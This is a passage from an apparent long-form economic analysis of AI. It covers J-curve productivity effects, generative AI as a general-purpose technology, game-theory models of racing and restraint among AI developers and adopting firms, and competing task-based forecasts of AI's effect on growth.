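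Syverson warns that even persistently slow measured growth would not show that AI is having no effect. He is right, but it would not show that AI is having an effect either. Suppose the reorganisation in the table had been a waste of time. Counted output would have stayed at 95 for all five years, instead of climbing from 95 to 97, and would have returned to 100 in year 6 without overshooting. Economists would struggle to tell the two cases apart until the overshoot, because many other things also move output by half a percent.

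The J-curve can therefore be tested. If spending on AI stopped accelerating and productivity growth did not then rise above its old rate within a few years, it would be hard to maintain that firms had been building valuable hidden assets. The test has a weakness, because someone can always say that the investment phase is still going on.

That defence has an arithmetic limit. In the table, putting a steady 5% of effort into reorganisation lowers measured growth only in year 1. To lower measured growth by a full percentage point every year, firms would have to move another 1% of all effort into reorganisation each year, and after ten years it would take up a tenth of all work. Surveys of how people spend their working time would show a shift that large.

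The uncounted investment needed to explain a slowdown grows quickly the longer the slowdown lasts, as the 2018 paper's figures for AI show. US output grew 2.17% a year from 2010 to 2017, against 2.72% from 2000 to 2007. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that $107 billion of uncounted investment would account for the missing 0.55% of output in 2017. That was 2.7 to 4.1 times the measured corporate spending on AI, a ratio they considered plausible. But to hold growth down by 0.55 points in each of seven years, uncounted investment would have had to reach about $750 billion a year by 2017, some 20 to 30 times the measured spending. They accepted that AI could explain little of the slowdown before 2017.

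Researchers can test the theory sooner on individual firms. If it is right, companies that adopt AI and reorganise around it should fall behind at first and overtake others later. Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Brynjolfsson, whom IP Carrier (2026) quotes, found "causal evidence of J-curve-shaped returns", with losses first and gains afterwards. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data on early industrial AI in which most firms followed this path. This is good evidence that the pattern exists, but it does not show how large the national effect will be, because a firm that overtakes its rivals may be taking their customers.

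The stock market method has its own weakness when applied to AI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) raises the possibility that investors have already priced in the later gains while the economy is still going through the early losses. If share prices are too high, the method will count the excess as hidden capital, and a crash in AI shares would then shrink the estimate though nothing inside the companies had changed.

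### The three marks applied to AI

*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, spring 2026) and *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu for the OECD, 2025) tested generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, against the three marks of a general-purpose technology. Both found it a strong candidate, although the evidence is much better for some marks than for others.

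There is good evidence that AI could be widely used, but the evidence that it is widely used is mixed. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, which summarises the OECD study, reports an estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers. Generative AI patents from 2000 to 2023 covered more than twenty areas. Software had the most, with 32,780, while life and medical sciences had 5,994 and banking and finance had 1,420. Actual use has been less even. Although surveys find many firms using AI for something, Baily and colleagues report that programmers, scientists and a few other groups accounted for a disproportionate share of requests to Claude in early 2025. Occupations with 87.6% of US employment sent requests roughly in proportion to their share of employment, or fewer.

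Continual improvement is the easiest mark to establish. Baily and colleagues count only improvements that deliver more for the same cost, so they exclude higher test scores that developers get by paying for more computing power. Even by this definition, progress has been very fast. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. A $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 chip performed 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a calculation fell almost sixtyfold.

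Further inventions are plentiful but harder to interpret. Baily and colleagues count ChatGPT itself among them, because it let anyone converse with a model that had mostly been accessible to programmers. They also list tools that can take on whole tasks for programmers, agents that book medical appointments and submit insurance claims, and software that connects models to robots. In the OECD study, more than 80% of generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 were cited by a later patent within three years, and those published in 2018 were cited by patents in 34 fields of technology.

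Patent counts are only a rough guide to inventiveness, because they partly reflect how keen a few large firms are to file. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, found that new generative AI inventions in published patents rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to over 37,000 in 2025. Nearly 3,000 of them came from SoftBank, almost all in 2025, which WIPO attributes to the company's investment strategy.

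Many of these inventions also came from companies that already sold software. To meet Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's third mark, hospitals, builders and insurers must invent things too, and reorganise as factories did when they removed their line shafts. In a 2024 study, Bresnahan found that the firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI were mostly those that needed to reorganise least, such as companies that had been digital from the start. Baily and colleagues, who cite the study, call it an open question whether the rest will follow.

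The need to check AI's work may be one obstacle. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* draws on an argument by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu that when AI does work almost for free, the limit becomes how much of it people can verify. A retailer in 1998 did not need a manager to check its computer's addition, but a law firm needs a lawyer to check a contract drafted by AI, because a mistake may stay hidden until there is a lawsuit. How much this matters depends on how reliable AI becomes and whether it can also do the checking.

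Even a technology with all three characteristics may not raise growth above its recent rate. Machine learning, cloud computing and other information technologies already contribute to that rate. Baily and colleagues point out that if those contributions are fading, generative AI has to replace them before it can raise growth above that rate.

### An invention that speeds up research

Baily and colleagues ask whether generative AI is also an invention that makes other inventions easier. In their examples, light bulbs raise output as people install them, and growth returns to normal once everyone has them. People keep finding new uses for the electric dynamo, which prolongs the gains. Microscopes make research more productive, so their effect can continue as long as research does.

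A technology that makes research more productive can eventually raise output more than one that gives a larger one-time gain. Suppose one technology raises output per hour by 5% over ten years, then has no further effect. Another makes research 10% more productive in a country where research adds 1.5% a year to output per hour. The second technology raises annual growth by 0.15 percentage points, for a total gain of about 1.5% after ten years. It overtakes the first after about 33 years, and its lead keeps widening. This assumes that new ideas do not get harder to find. If they do, as many economists believe, the boost to growth gradually fades.

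*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of inventions that improve the process of invention to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1925 and the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 described hybrid corn as a method for breeding better corn for each locality. The paper classifies hybrid corn as an invention that speeds up research but is not useful in many industries. It classifies steam and electricity as useful almost everywhere but not mainly as research tools. Computing and deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, are classified as both widely useful and able to speed up research.

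As evidence, Baily and colleagues describe researchers using generative AI to sharpen telescope images, simulate drugs and materials before testing them, and write grant applications. They also report that about 60 listed US companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research since 2023, and that American AI patents have been about 50% above their earlier level since 2019. This shows that researchers use AI and companies talk about it, but it is weak evidence that research has become more productive, because the patents are for AI itself, not for things invented with its help. Most of the evidence also predates the models of 2026, so it may understate what AI does for research now.

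Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to affect growth sooner than steam did, because it improves activities that are already large. Steam engine production reached 4% of Britain's economy only in the 1860s, around a century after the technology arrived. Software production and delivery already make up about 4% of some economies, and the wider group of activities that includes research, design and marketing makes up 10% to 15%. Under the cost-share rule, a given improvement in activities this large has a noticeable effect immediately. This is a good reason not to assume another forty-year wait, but it depends on AI improving most of that work, not just coding.

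### Judging a technology before the results are in

Some economists doubt that anyone can identify a general-purpose technology except in hindsight. The usual list, which Baily and colleagues adapt from the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, contains only successes, including writing, the waterwheel, the three-masted sailing ship, the railway and the internet. A fair test of the three marks would also include technologies that seemed to have them early on and then stalled. In the 1950s, for example, enthusiasts expected nuclear energy to power ships, preserve food, dig canals and make electricity "too cheap to meter". It found lasting uses, mainly in power stations, warships and medicine, but it is rarely ranked with electricity.

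An early verdict also depends on what counts as the technology. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of identifying AI inventions among US patents from 1990 to 2019. The four agreed on little more than 1% of the patents, so the answer to whether AI spreads widely or prompts other inventions may depend on the method used.

It is also hard to date a technology's first usable product. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts fourteen years from the breakthrough to the first usable product for electricity, and six years for both computers and AI. For AI, it uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Few people would have picked GPT-2 at the time, since it wrote plausible paragraphs but had almost no commercial use, and it looks like a starting point now because ChatGPT followed.

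The label is also a poor guide to the size of a technology's effect on growth. The list that includes electricity also includes lean production, a way of running factories with little stock or waste, and the computer, whose boom lasted nine years. Forecasting growth from AI requires figures beyond the three marks, such as AI's share of costs, how easily it replaces other inputs, and how many firms outside the software industry have changed the way they work.

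## Models of why rivals do not hold back, 2013 to 2026

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since 2013, economists and philosophers have used it to study whether rivals in AI would hold back without a government order, such as the one that closed American factories in 1918. Their models reach different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about who is harmed and what rivals know about each other.

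In a simple example of the basic problem, two competitors each choose whether to cap their use of AI. If both cap it, neither gains or loses. If only one does not, it gains $1 million and its rival loses $4 million. If neither does, each loses $3 million, perhaps because both spend heavily on AI and a price war then passes all the savings on to customers.

| | Rival caps | Rival uncaps |
|---|---|---|
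| Firm caps | 0 | −4 |
| Firm uncaps | +1 | −3 |

Uncapping leaves a firm $1 million better off whatever its rival does. If the rival caps, the firm gains $1 million instead of nothing, and if the rival uncaps, it loses $3 million instead of $4 million. Both firms therefore uncap and lose $3 million each, although they would have lost nothing if both had capped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to cap do not help, because a firm that believes its rival's promise still does better by uncapping.

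Now suppose the government charges each uncapped firm $2 million. A firm that uncaps alone now loses $1 million instead of gaining $1 million, and if both uncap, each loses $5 million instead of $3 million. Capping is better whatever the other firm does, so both firms cap and neither pays the charge. Any charge above $1 million would work, but it has to apply to both firms. If only one faces it, because the other is abroad, the foreign firm uncaps and the domestic firm loses $4 million.

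Such a charge could be a fee on each token. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models competing firms that each choose how much to produce, and assumes that accidents rise in proportion to the tokens the firms use. The fee raises the firms' costs, so they produce less and use fewer tokens.

The conclusion depends on the numbers in the table, which are made up. The main disagreement is about whether actual rivals face similar numbers.

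### A race to build the first powerful AI

The best-known early model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), concerns the companies that build AI. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

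Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, and a team considers cutting its safety level by 0.01. If skill varies between 0 and *μ*, the cut raises the team's chance of winning by 0.01/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, where *s* is the common safety level and *e* is enmity. Against that, the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case disaster is now 0.01 more likely. The two effects balance when

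*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more teams, each has less to lose from cutting safety, because it probably wasn't going to win.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a case in which skill varies between 0 and 2, so abandoning all precautions is worth half that range.

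| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if teams know nobody's skill | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this table, the risk rises with more teams, more enmity and, to the researchers' surprise, more information. When everyone's skill is public, the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is. If it chose a safety level above its lead divided by the enmity, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. A leader that is 0.3 ahead at an enmity of 1 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

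However, adding teams makes the race safer when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. If skill varies between 0 and 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Each team in this model chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others. The model also has a single prize, whereas several companies sell advanced AI in 2026. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, drop the fixed skill levels and let firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. They too find that splitting an industry into more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above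 a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers can therefore improve matters in some circumstances, though they leave customers with fewer sellers.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it increased the risk to the participant's own winnings, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants' choices depended on what their opponents did, their own initial choices and their fear of falling behind, and not only on their appetite for risk. This supports the idea that rivalry encourages recklessness, although volunteers playing for small sums have no board, regulator or insurer to answer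 to. It also suggests that people respond to a rival's caution, which a player in a true prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to do.

### When each firm bears a fraction of the damage

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the rivalry argument for ordinary companies. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all of the savings on wages, but because workers are also customers, their lost spending hurts every firm in the market.

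In the model, *N* identical firms each decide what share of their jobs to automate. Each automated job saves the firm *s* and removes *ℓ* of demand for the industry's products. This lost demand is the worker's wage, times the share of that wage that new work or benefits fail to replace, times the fraction of income that workers spend on the industry's products. Besides the price of the AI, the first job costs almost nothing extra to automate, and the extra cost rises steadily to *k* for the last job.

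The firms share the market equally, so a firm that automates one more job loses only *ℓ*/*N* in sales. It keeps automating until the extra cost of the next job uses up the rest of the saving. When a share *a* of the jobs is already automated, that extra cost is *k* × *a*, so the firm stops where *s* − *ℓ*/*N* = *k* × *a*. If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss *ℓ*. This gives

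- each firm deciding alone: *a* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*
- all firms deciding together: *a* = (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

For example, if ten firms have jobs that pay $50,000 and AI can do each job for $20,000, *s* is $30,000. If laid-off workers replace 30% of their income and spend half of their income on the industry's products, *ℓ* is 0.7 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $17,500. Each firm bears a tenth of that lost demand, $1,750, for each job it automates. If *k* is $40,000, each firm automates 28,250/40,000 of its jobs, or about 71%. If the firms decided together, they would automate 12,500/40,000, or about 31%.

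Compared with no automation, each firm ends up about $1,150 worse off per job in its original workforce when all ten automate to 71%. If all ten had stopped at 31%, each would have been about $1,950 per job better off. But a firm that stopped at 31% while the other nine went to 71% would lose about $4,250 per job. A firm's formula for how much to automate does not include its rivals' decisions, so it makes the same choice whatever it expects them to do, even if it foresees the losses.

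A tax of *ℓ* × (1 − 1/*N*) per automated job, here $15,750, would make each firm bear the full loss from the jobs it automates, and each would then automate 31% of its jobs. A tax on profits would not change how much firms automate, because the level of automation that maximises profit before tax also maximises it after tax. A partial agreement would not last. If five of the ten firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would automate 53% of their jobs and each gain about $600 per job compared with no agreement. The five outsiders would each gain about $1,500 per job without giving up anything, so every member would rather be an outsider.

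The arithmetic is correct, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half of their income on their own industry's products. A paralegal, for example, spends almost nothing on law firms. If the figure were 1% instead of 50%, *ℓ* would be $350, and the gap between separate and joint decisions would shrink from 39 percentage points to less than 1. The assumption makes more sense for the whole economy, but at that scale a central bank or a government can act to replace lost spending.

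The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their higher profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, but this changes little in the example above. If owners spent half of their profits there, the automated share would fall only from 71% to 67%. The results change much more if displaced workers find new jobs. When new work fully replaces the lost income, the gap disappears, and when the new jobs pay more than the old ones, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely in the near term because workers in earlier waves of layoffs suffered large and lasting falls in earnings.

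A further objection is that part of what the firms lose is a gain to their customers. In the basic model each firm goes on producing the same amount, so lower spending shows up entirely as lower prices, and customers get the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure profits and wages in money, which leaves out this gain, and conclude that automation beyond the joint optimum is pure waste. That optimum is the level of automation that keeps the ten firms' combined profits highest, and competition authorities would have good reason to treat an agreement to stay there as a cartel.

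The paper is therefore better evidence that individual firms will not hold back than that they should. According to the paper, layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which anyone could observe the effect. The sign would be profits falling across an industry of many small competitors during large layoffs, since cheaper production should normally raise profits.

### When rivals' use of AI makes it less valuable

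A firm can have less reason to adopt AI once its competitors have done so, as the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans showed in *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (2022). He treats AI as a tool for prediction. In his model, many small firms sell a perishable product, such as fresh bread, and have to hire workers before they know how strong demand will be. A firm that adopts AI learns the level of demand before it hires.

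Suppose the price is $0.50 on half of all days and $1.50 on the other half. A firm without AI plans for the average price of $1 and earns, say, $250,000 a year. The first firm to buy AI can predict the price, so it produces 50% less on low-price days and 50% more on high-price days, which raises its profit by $62,500. But when many firms do this, supply falls on low-price days and rises on high-price days, so prices vary less and predicting them is worth less.

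| Share of firms using AI | Price on bad and good days | Yearly gain from AI, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $0.50 and $1.50 | $62,500 |
| Half | $0.60 and $1.40 | $40,000 |
| All | $0.67 and $1.33 | $27,800 |

If AI costs $40,000 a year, adoption stops when half the firms have it. The others lose nothing by going without, because the average price is still $1 and they still earn $250,000. Rivals' AI may even help them. Firms with AI hire more workers when they expect strong demand, which pushes up local wages, so a firm without AI can learn something about demand by watching wages.

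The result depends on how much of production AI can adjust. In the example, labour has a weight of exactly one-half in production. Adoption by others raises the average price and benefits firms that hold out if labour's weight is below one-half, but lowers the price and hurts them if it is above. Gans concludes that in the second case every firm adopts as long as adopting is profitable for the first. His proposition also covers a weight of exactly one-half, but his own example contradicts it there, because the gain from adopting falls as adoption spreads.

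Gans wrote before ChatGPT, and his model suits AI that forecasts a bakery's sales better than AI that writes software or answers customers. AI that takes over whole tasks is closer to an ordinary cost-cutting machine, which lowers prices and reduces the profits of any firm without it. Gans agrees that the more of a firm's work AI affects, the more competition will push firms to adopt it. The claim that firms have no choice about adopting AI is therefore more plausible for software companies than for businesses that use it to slightly improve a few decisions.

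Even when AI replaces workers outright, adoption by some firms can make it easier for their rivals to do without AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025), firms that adopt AI lay off workers, who then accept lower wages elsewhere, making it cheaper for other firms to keep working without AI. AI developers can also be tempted to let rivals experiment first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that competition can push developers to release products too early, when being first is valuable, or too late, when each hopes another will try first.

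### Sellers who limit supply by price

Rivalry among buyers is a poor guide to what sellers will do. If firms cannot do without AI, a seller with few competitors can charge them more for it. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton study a country that buys its AI from a single foreign supplier, which can charge a fee for each unit of use and a fixed fee for access.

The highest usage fee that firms will pay depends on what it would cost them to produce without AI. In their model, that limit is

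highest usage fee = *m* × [*F* / (*F* + *φ*)]^(1/(σ−1)) − *w*

where *m* is the cost of making one unit the old way, *w* is the cost of the skilled labour that a firm still needs with AI, *F* is a firm's other fixed costs, *φ* is the access fee and σ measures how readily customers switch between competing products. Suppose *m* is $100, *w* is $40 and σ is 3. With no access fee, the supplier can charge up to $60 a unit. If other fixed costs are $100,000 and the supplier adds an access fee of $21,000, the limit falls to about $51. If layoffs elsewhere lower wages so that the old method costs only $90, the limit without an access fee falls from $60 to $50.

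Athey and Scott Morton find that the supplier usually charges as much as this limit allows. Most of the savings from AI then go to the supplier, and the buyers' competition with each other does not protect them. A government that caps only the usage fee or only the access fee achieves little, because the supplier raises the other. High usage fees make products more expensive, and high access fees reduce the number of firms that can afford to enter.

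Workers can be harmed twice, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". They lose their jobs when cheap AI arrives. When the price of AI later rises, firms that have reorganised around it do not rehire them unless the rise is large enough to make the old method cheaper again. Meanwhile, the higher price of AI makes goods more expensive for everyone, including those workers.

A supplier can also limit AI by lowering its quality. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that sells independent developers access to AI models running on its computers and also has its own application that competes with theirs. The company sets the price and quality of the developers' access, so it can favour its own application by making their service slower or less reliable. The paper's model has only one supplier and uses a single number for developers who close down and those who switch to another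 provider. It therefore shows why a supplier might degrade service but not how well competition would prevent it.

No country buys all its AI from one company, so these are extreme cases. The standard textbook model of competition in quantities gives an idea of how quickly market power weakens as sellers are added. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and *N* identical sellers each decide how much to supply, together they supply *N*/(*N* + 1) of what a perfectly competitive market would. One seller supplies half, two supply two-thirds and nine supply 90%. Open-weight models limit sellers' power further, because a customer can run one on rented computers if fees get too high. But Korinek and Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the market may tend to concentrate over time, partly because the same companies may come to own several stages of the business,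 from chips to applications.

Sellers with market power can therefore compete and still engage in a kind of rationing. They supply less in order to charge more because this maximises their profits, so it is not restraint and requires no agreement between them.

### What makes joint restraint stable

Joint restraint can still last without a government to enforce it. Four things help:

- harm that falls on whoever causes it
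- conduct that rivals can check
- repeated dealings
- a small number of actors

Incentives change if uncapping harms the firm that does it. In the two-firm example, suppose that being the only firm to uncap costs $1 million instead of earning $1 million, perhaps because of lawsuits or accidents. A firm now does better to cap if its rival caps (0 against −1), but still does better to uncap if its rival uncaps (−3 against −4). Both "everyone caps" and "everyone uncaps" are now stable, and the firms must trust each other enough to reach the first, which is better for both.

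Some AI executives describe their situation this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum that January. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In a prisoner's dilemma, a purely self-interested company would not pause even if every competitor did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related case against treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing brings greater dangers and smaller rewards than its advocates suppose, and makes opponents more likely to race.

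How much harm does it take? Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading company gets ahead of that research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. For example, suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's own profits by 60% a year and lowers its rival's by 40%, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. If the risk of disaster is constant once the leader is ahead, their formulas give three outcomes:

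| Yearly risk of disaster when ahead of safety research | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | The companies race |
| 10% to 30% | Racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable |
| Above 30% | Keeping pace is stable and endless racing is not |

If both companies race, each one's profits grow by 20% a year, and if both keep pace with safety research, by 10%. Both therefore prefer to race if the risk is no more than 10% a year. Above that, both would rather keep pace with safety research, but a leader that slows down alone gives up 30 percentage points of profit growth, so it may not do so unless the risk is above 30%.

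These thresholds are very high because the companies count only their own lost profits. A disaster that killed many people would harm the public far more than the companies' shareholders. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would slow down at lower levels of risk if they cared about the wider harm. Laws that made developers pay for that harm would have a similar effect, up to the point of bankruptcy.

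In the middle range, restraint depends on whether each company can check what the other is doing. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a company could race in secret and build a lead that its rival could not close later. In the same example, if the companies discount future profits at 25% a year and the yearly risk is 11%, joint restraint survives only if hidden progress is discovered within about four months. At a yearly risk of 15%, it survives a delay in discovery of about 20 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, observe companies' internal work.

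Information helps in this model, although it increased the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. The teams there learn how skilled their rivals are and then choose their precautions once, so a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. In this model, companies learn what their rivals are doing and can respond, which gives them a reason to slow down when a rival does.

Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops cannot start again, so each would rather stop second. Each also suspects that the other might never stop. When trust is very low, the companies race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Even faster detection makes it safe to stop first.

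Repeated dealings can lead firms to hold back because each has something to lose later. Suppose the two firms in the original game meet every year, and each caps until the other breaks the cap, after which both uncap for good. A firm that breaks the cap gains $1 million once and then loses $3 million every year. It will keep to the cap as long as a dollar of next year's profit is worth more than 25 cents to it today. That threshold rises to 50 cents if cheating stays hidden for two years, and to about 71 cents if it stays hidden for four. A company that is close to bankruptcy, or that expects to win the race outright next year, may not value the future that highly.

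The more rivals a firm has, the more it gains by expanding output while the others hold back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) considers firms that become more productive and can either work shorter hours or produce more. Suppose that output per hour rises 25%, customers' total spending is fixed, and costs that depend on hours worked equal half of revenue. If every firm cuts its hours, each saves money. With two firms, one that keeps its hours and produces more while the other cuts back earns more than it would by also cutting back, and the difference is about 11% of that saving. With ten firms the difference is about 120% of the saving, and it approaches 150% as the number of firms grows.

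By these tests, the companies at the frontier of AI are much better placed to hold back together than the companies that use it. There are few frontier companies, they expect to compete for years, and a serious accident at one could lead to regulation or public anger that affects them all, although none yet knows much about what happens in the others' laboratories. Millions of businesses buy AI. A law firm can't see how many tokens its competitors use, and if it gives up a profitable service for the good of the profession, most of the benefit goes to other firms.

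## Forecasts of growth from AI, 2023 to 2026

Competition may force firms to buy AI even if AI does little to speed up economic growth. Forecasts of its effect on growth range from almost nothing to an economy that doubles every year. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could bring growth of "30%/year and beyond". The forecasts differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how much work AI can do, how quickly firms will hand that work over, and how much the remaining work will limit growth.

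### Adding up the tasks

Acemoglu divided the economy into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or answering a customer, and asked how much AI would save on each. This is an application of the cost-share rule. The French economists Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write the calculation as a product of four numbers:

productivity gain over ten years = share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect × share of those tasks where AI is worth using × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the tasks' value

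With Acemoglu's inputs, AI could affect 20% of GDP and would be worth using on 23% of that, or 4.6% of GDP. AI saves 27% of labour costs on those tasks, and labour accounts for 53.5% of their value, so the tasks become about 14% cheaper. A 14% saving on 4.6% of GDP raises productivity by 0.66% over a decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP can rise by more than productivity because firms also invest more. MIT Sloan reports that Acemoglu expected GDP to rise by about 1.1% over the decade, and by 1.8% at most.

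Aghion and Bunel put their own numbers into the same formula and got 6.8%, ten times Acemoglu's forecast. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two forecasts. The last column below shows what Acemoglu's forecast would become if only that row's input changed to Aghion and Bunel's value.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with only this input changed |
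|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth using | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the tasks' value | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |

The largest part of the gap between the forecasts comes from the share of tasks that AI could affect. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of whether a language model could greatly reduce the time individual tasks take. The 60% comes from a study of the human abilities that jobs require. It is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assumed that the share of GDP would be similar. This part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring and has little to do with how good anyone expected AI to become.

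The next input, the share of tasks in which using AI is profitable, does depend on future costs. A study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, found that at existing costs American firms would profit from using it in only 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel objected that computing gets cheaper. The computer vision study estimates that the share would reach about 50% after ten years if the cost of computing fell 22% a year, and about 80% if it fell 50% a year.

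Both forecasts drew on the same few experiments to estimate the saving in labour costs. Acemoglu averaged gains of 14% for customer service staff and 40% for writers and analysts. Aghion and Bunel used a later figure of 25% for customer service, because the gain grew as staff got used to the tool. They also added an experiment in which programmers gained 56%.

Aghion and Bunel got between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year by taking the lowest and highest plausible value of each input. They also made estimates based on earlier technologies instead of tasks. If AI matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it would add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth, and if it matched the American computer boom, it would add 0.8 points. They expected either boost to end once firms had finished adopting AI. In December 2026 the vice-president of the European Central Bank said that rapid adoption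 could add up to 0.4 points a year in the euro area for ten years, according to Business AM's *Snellere invoering van AI kan productiviteit in de eurozone fors verhogen* (2026). That figure is between the two task-based forecasts.

### How the 2024 inputs have aged

Both forecasts relied on research available by the middle of 2024. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives newer estimates of three of the inputs. It was written for the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic.

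Acemoglu's estimate that AI could affect 20% of tasks now looks low. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by late 2025 people were making significant use of Claude in tasks that fill about 14% of American working time, and about 22% in office, sales and professional jobs. They count only Claude, and they give half weight to use that merely assists a worker. They also note that ratings from the line of research behind Acemoglu's figure put the share of tasks that language models could do as high as about half.

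The cost of computing has also fallen faster than either forecast assumed. Baily and colleagues reported that training costs halved about every eight months, or by about 65% a year, a faster fall than any in the computer vision study. But a hospital that adopts AI also pays to connect it to patient records and to check its work, and those costs have not fallen nearly as fast.

The estimated cost saving has changed least. In mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues used field trials and the experience of leading firms to estimate that AI raises productivity by 35% to 57% on the tasks it is used for. That makes each task 26% to 36% cheaper, close to the range between the two 2024 forecasts. Estimates from people's conversations with Claude are much higher, at about five times the usual output, but people tend to use an assistant for tasks it is good at.

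The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the productivity gain Acemoglu forecast for ten years has already occurred. Korinek and colleagues assume that workers use AI about 10% of the time on the tasks it affects. Multiplying 14% by this 10%, a log gain of 0.30 to 0.45 and labour's 60% share of income gives a productivity gain of 0.25% to 0.4% by mid-2026, roughly half of Acemoglu's forecast. The 10% is a judgement based on surveys of firms, and the gain would halve if the true figure were 5%. Even then, Acemoglu's forecast can hold only if adoption slows sharply from here.

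Acemoglu has not dismissed the possibility of larger effects. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that he and more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed a letter in July 2026 asking governments to prepare for a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". Signing the letter does not amount to making a new forecast.

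### Why the slowest task limits output

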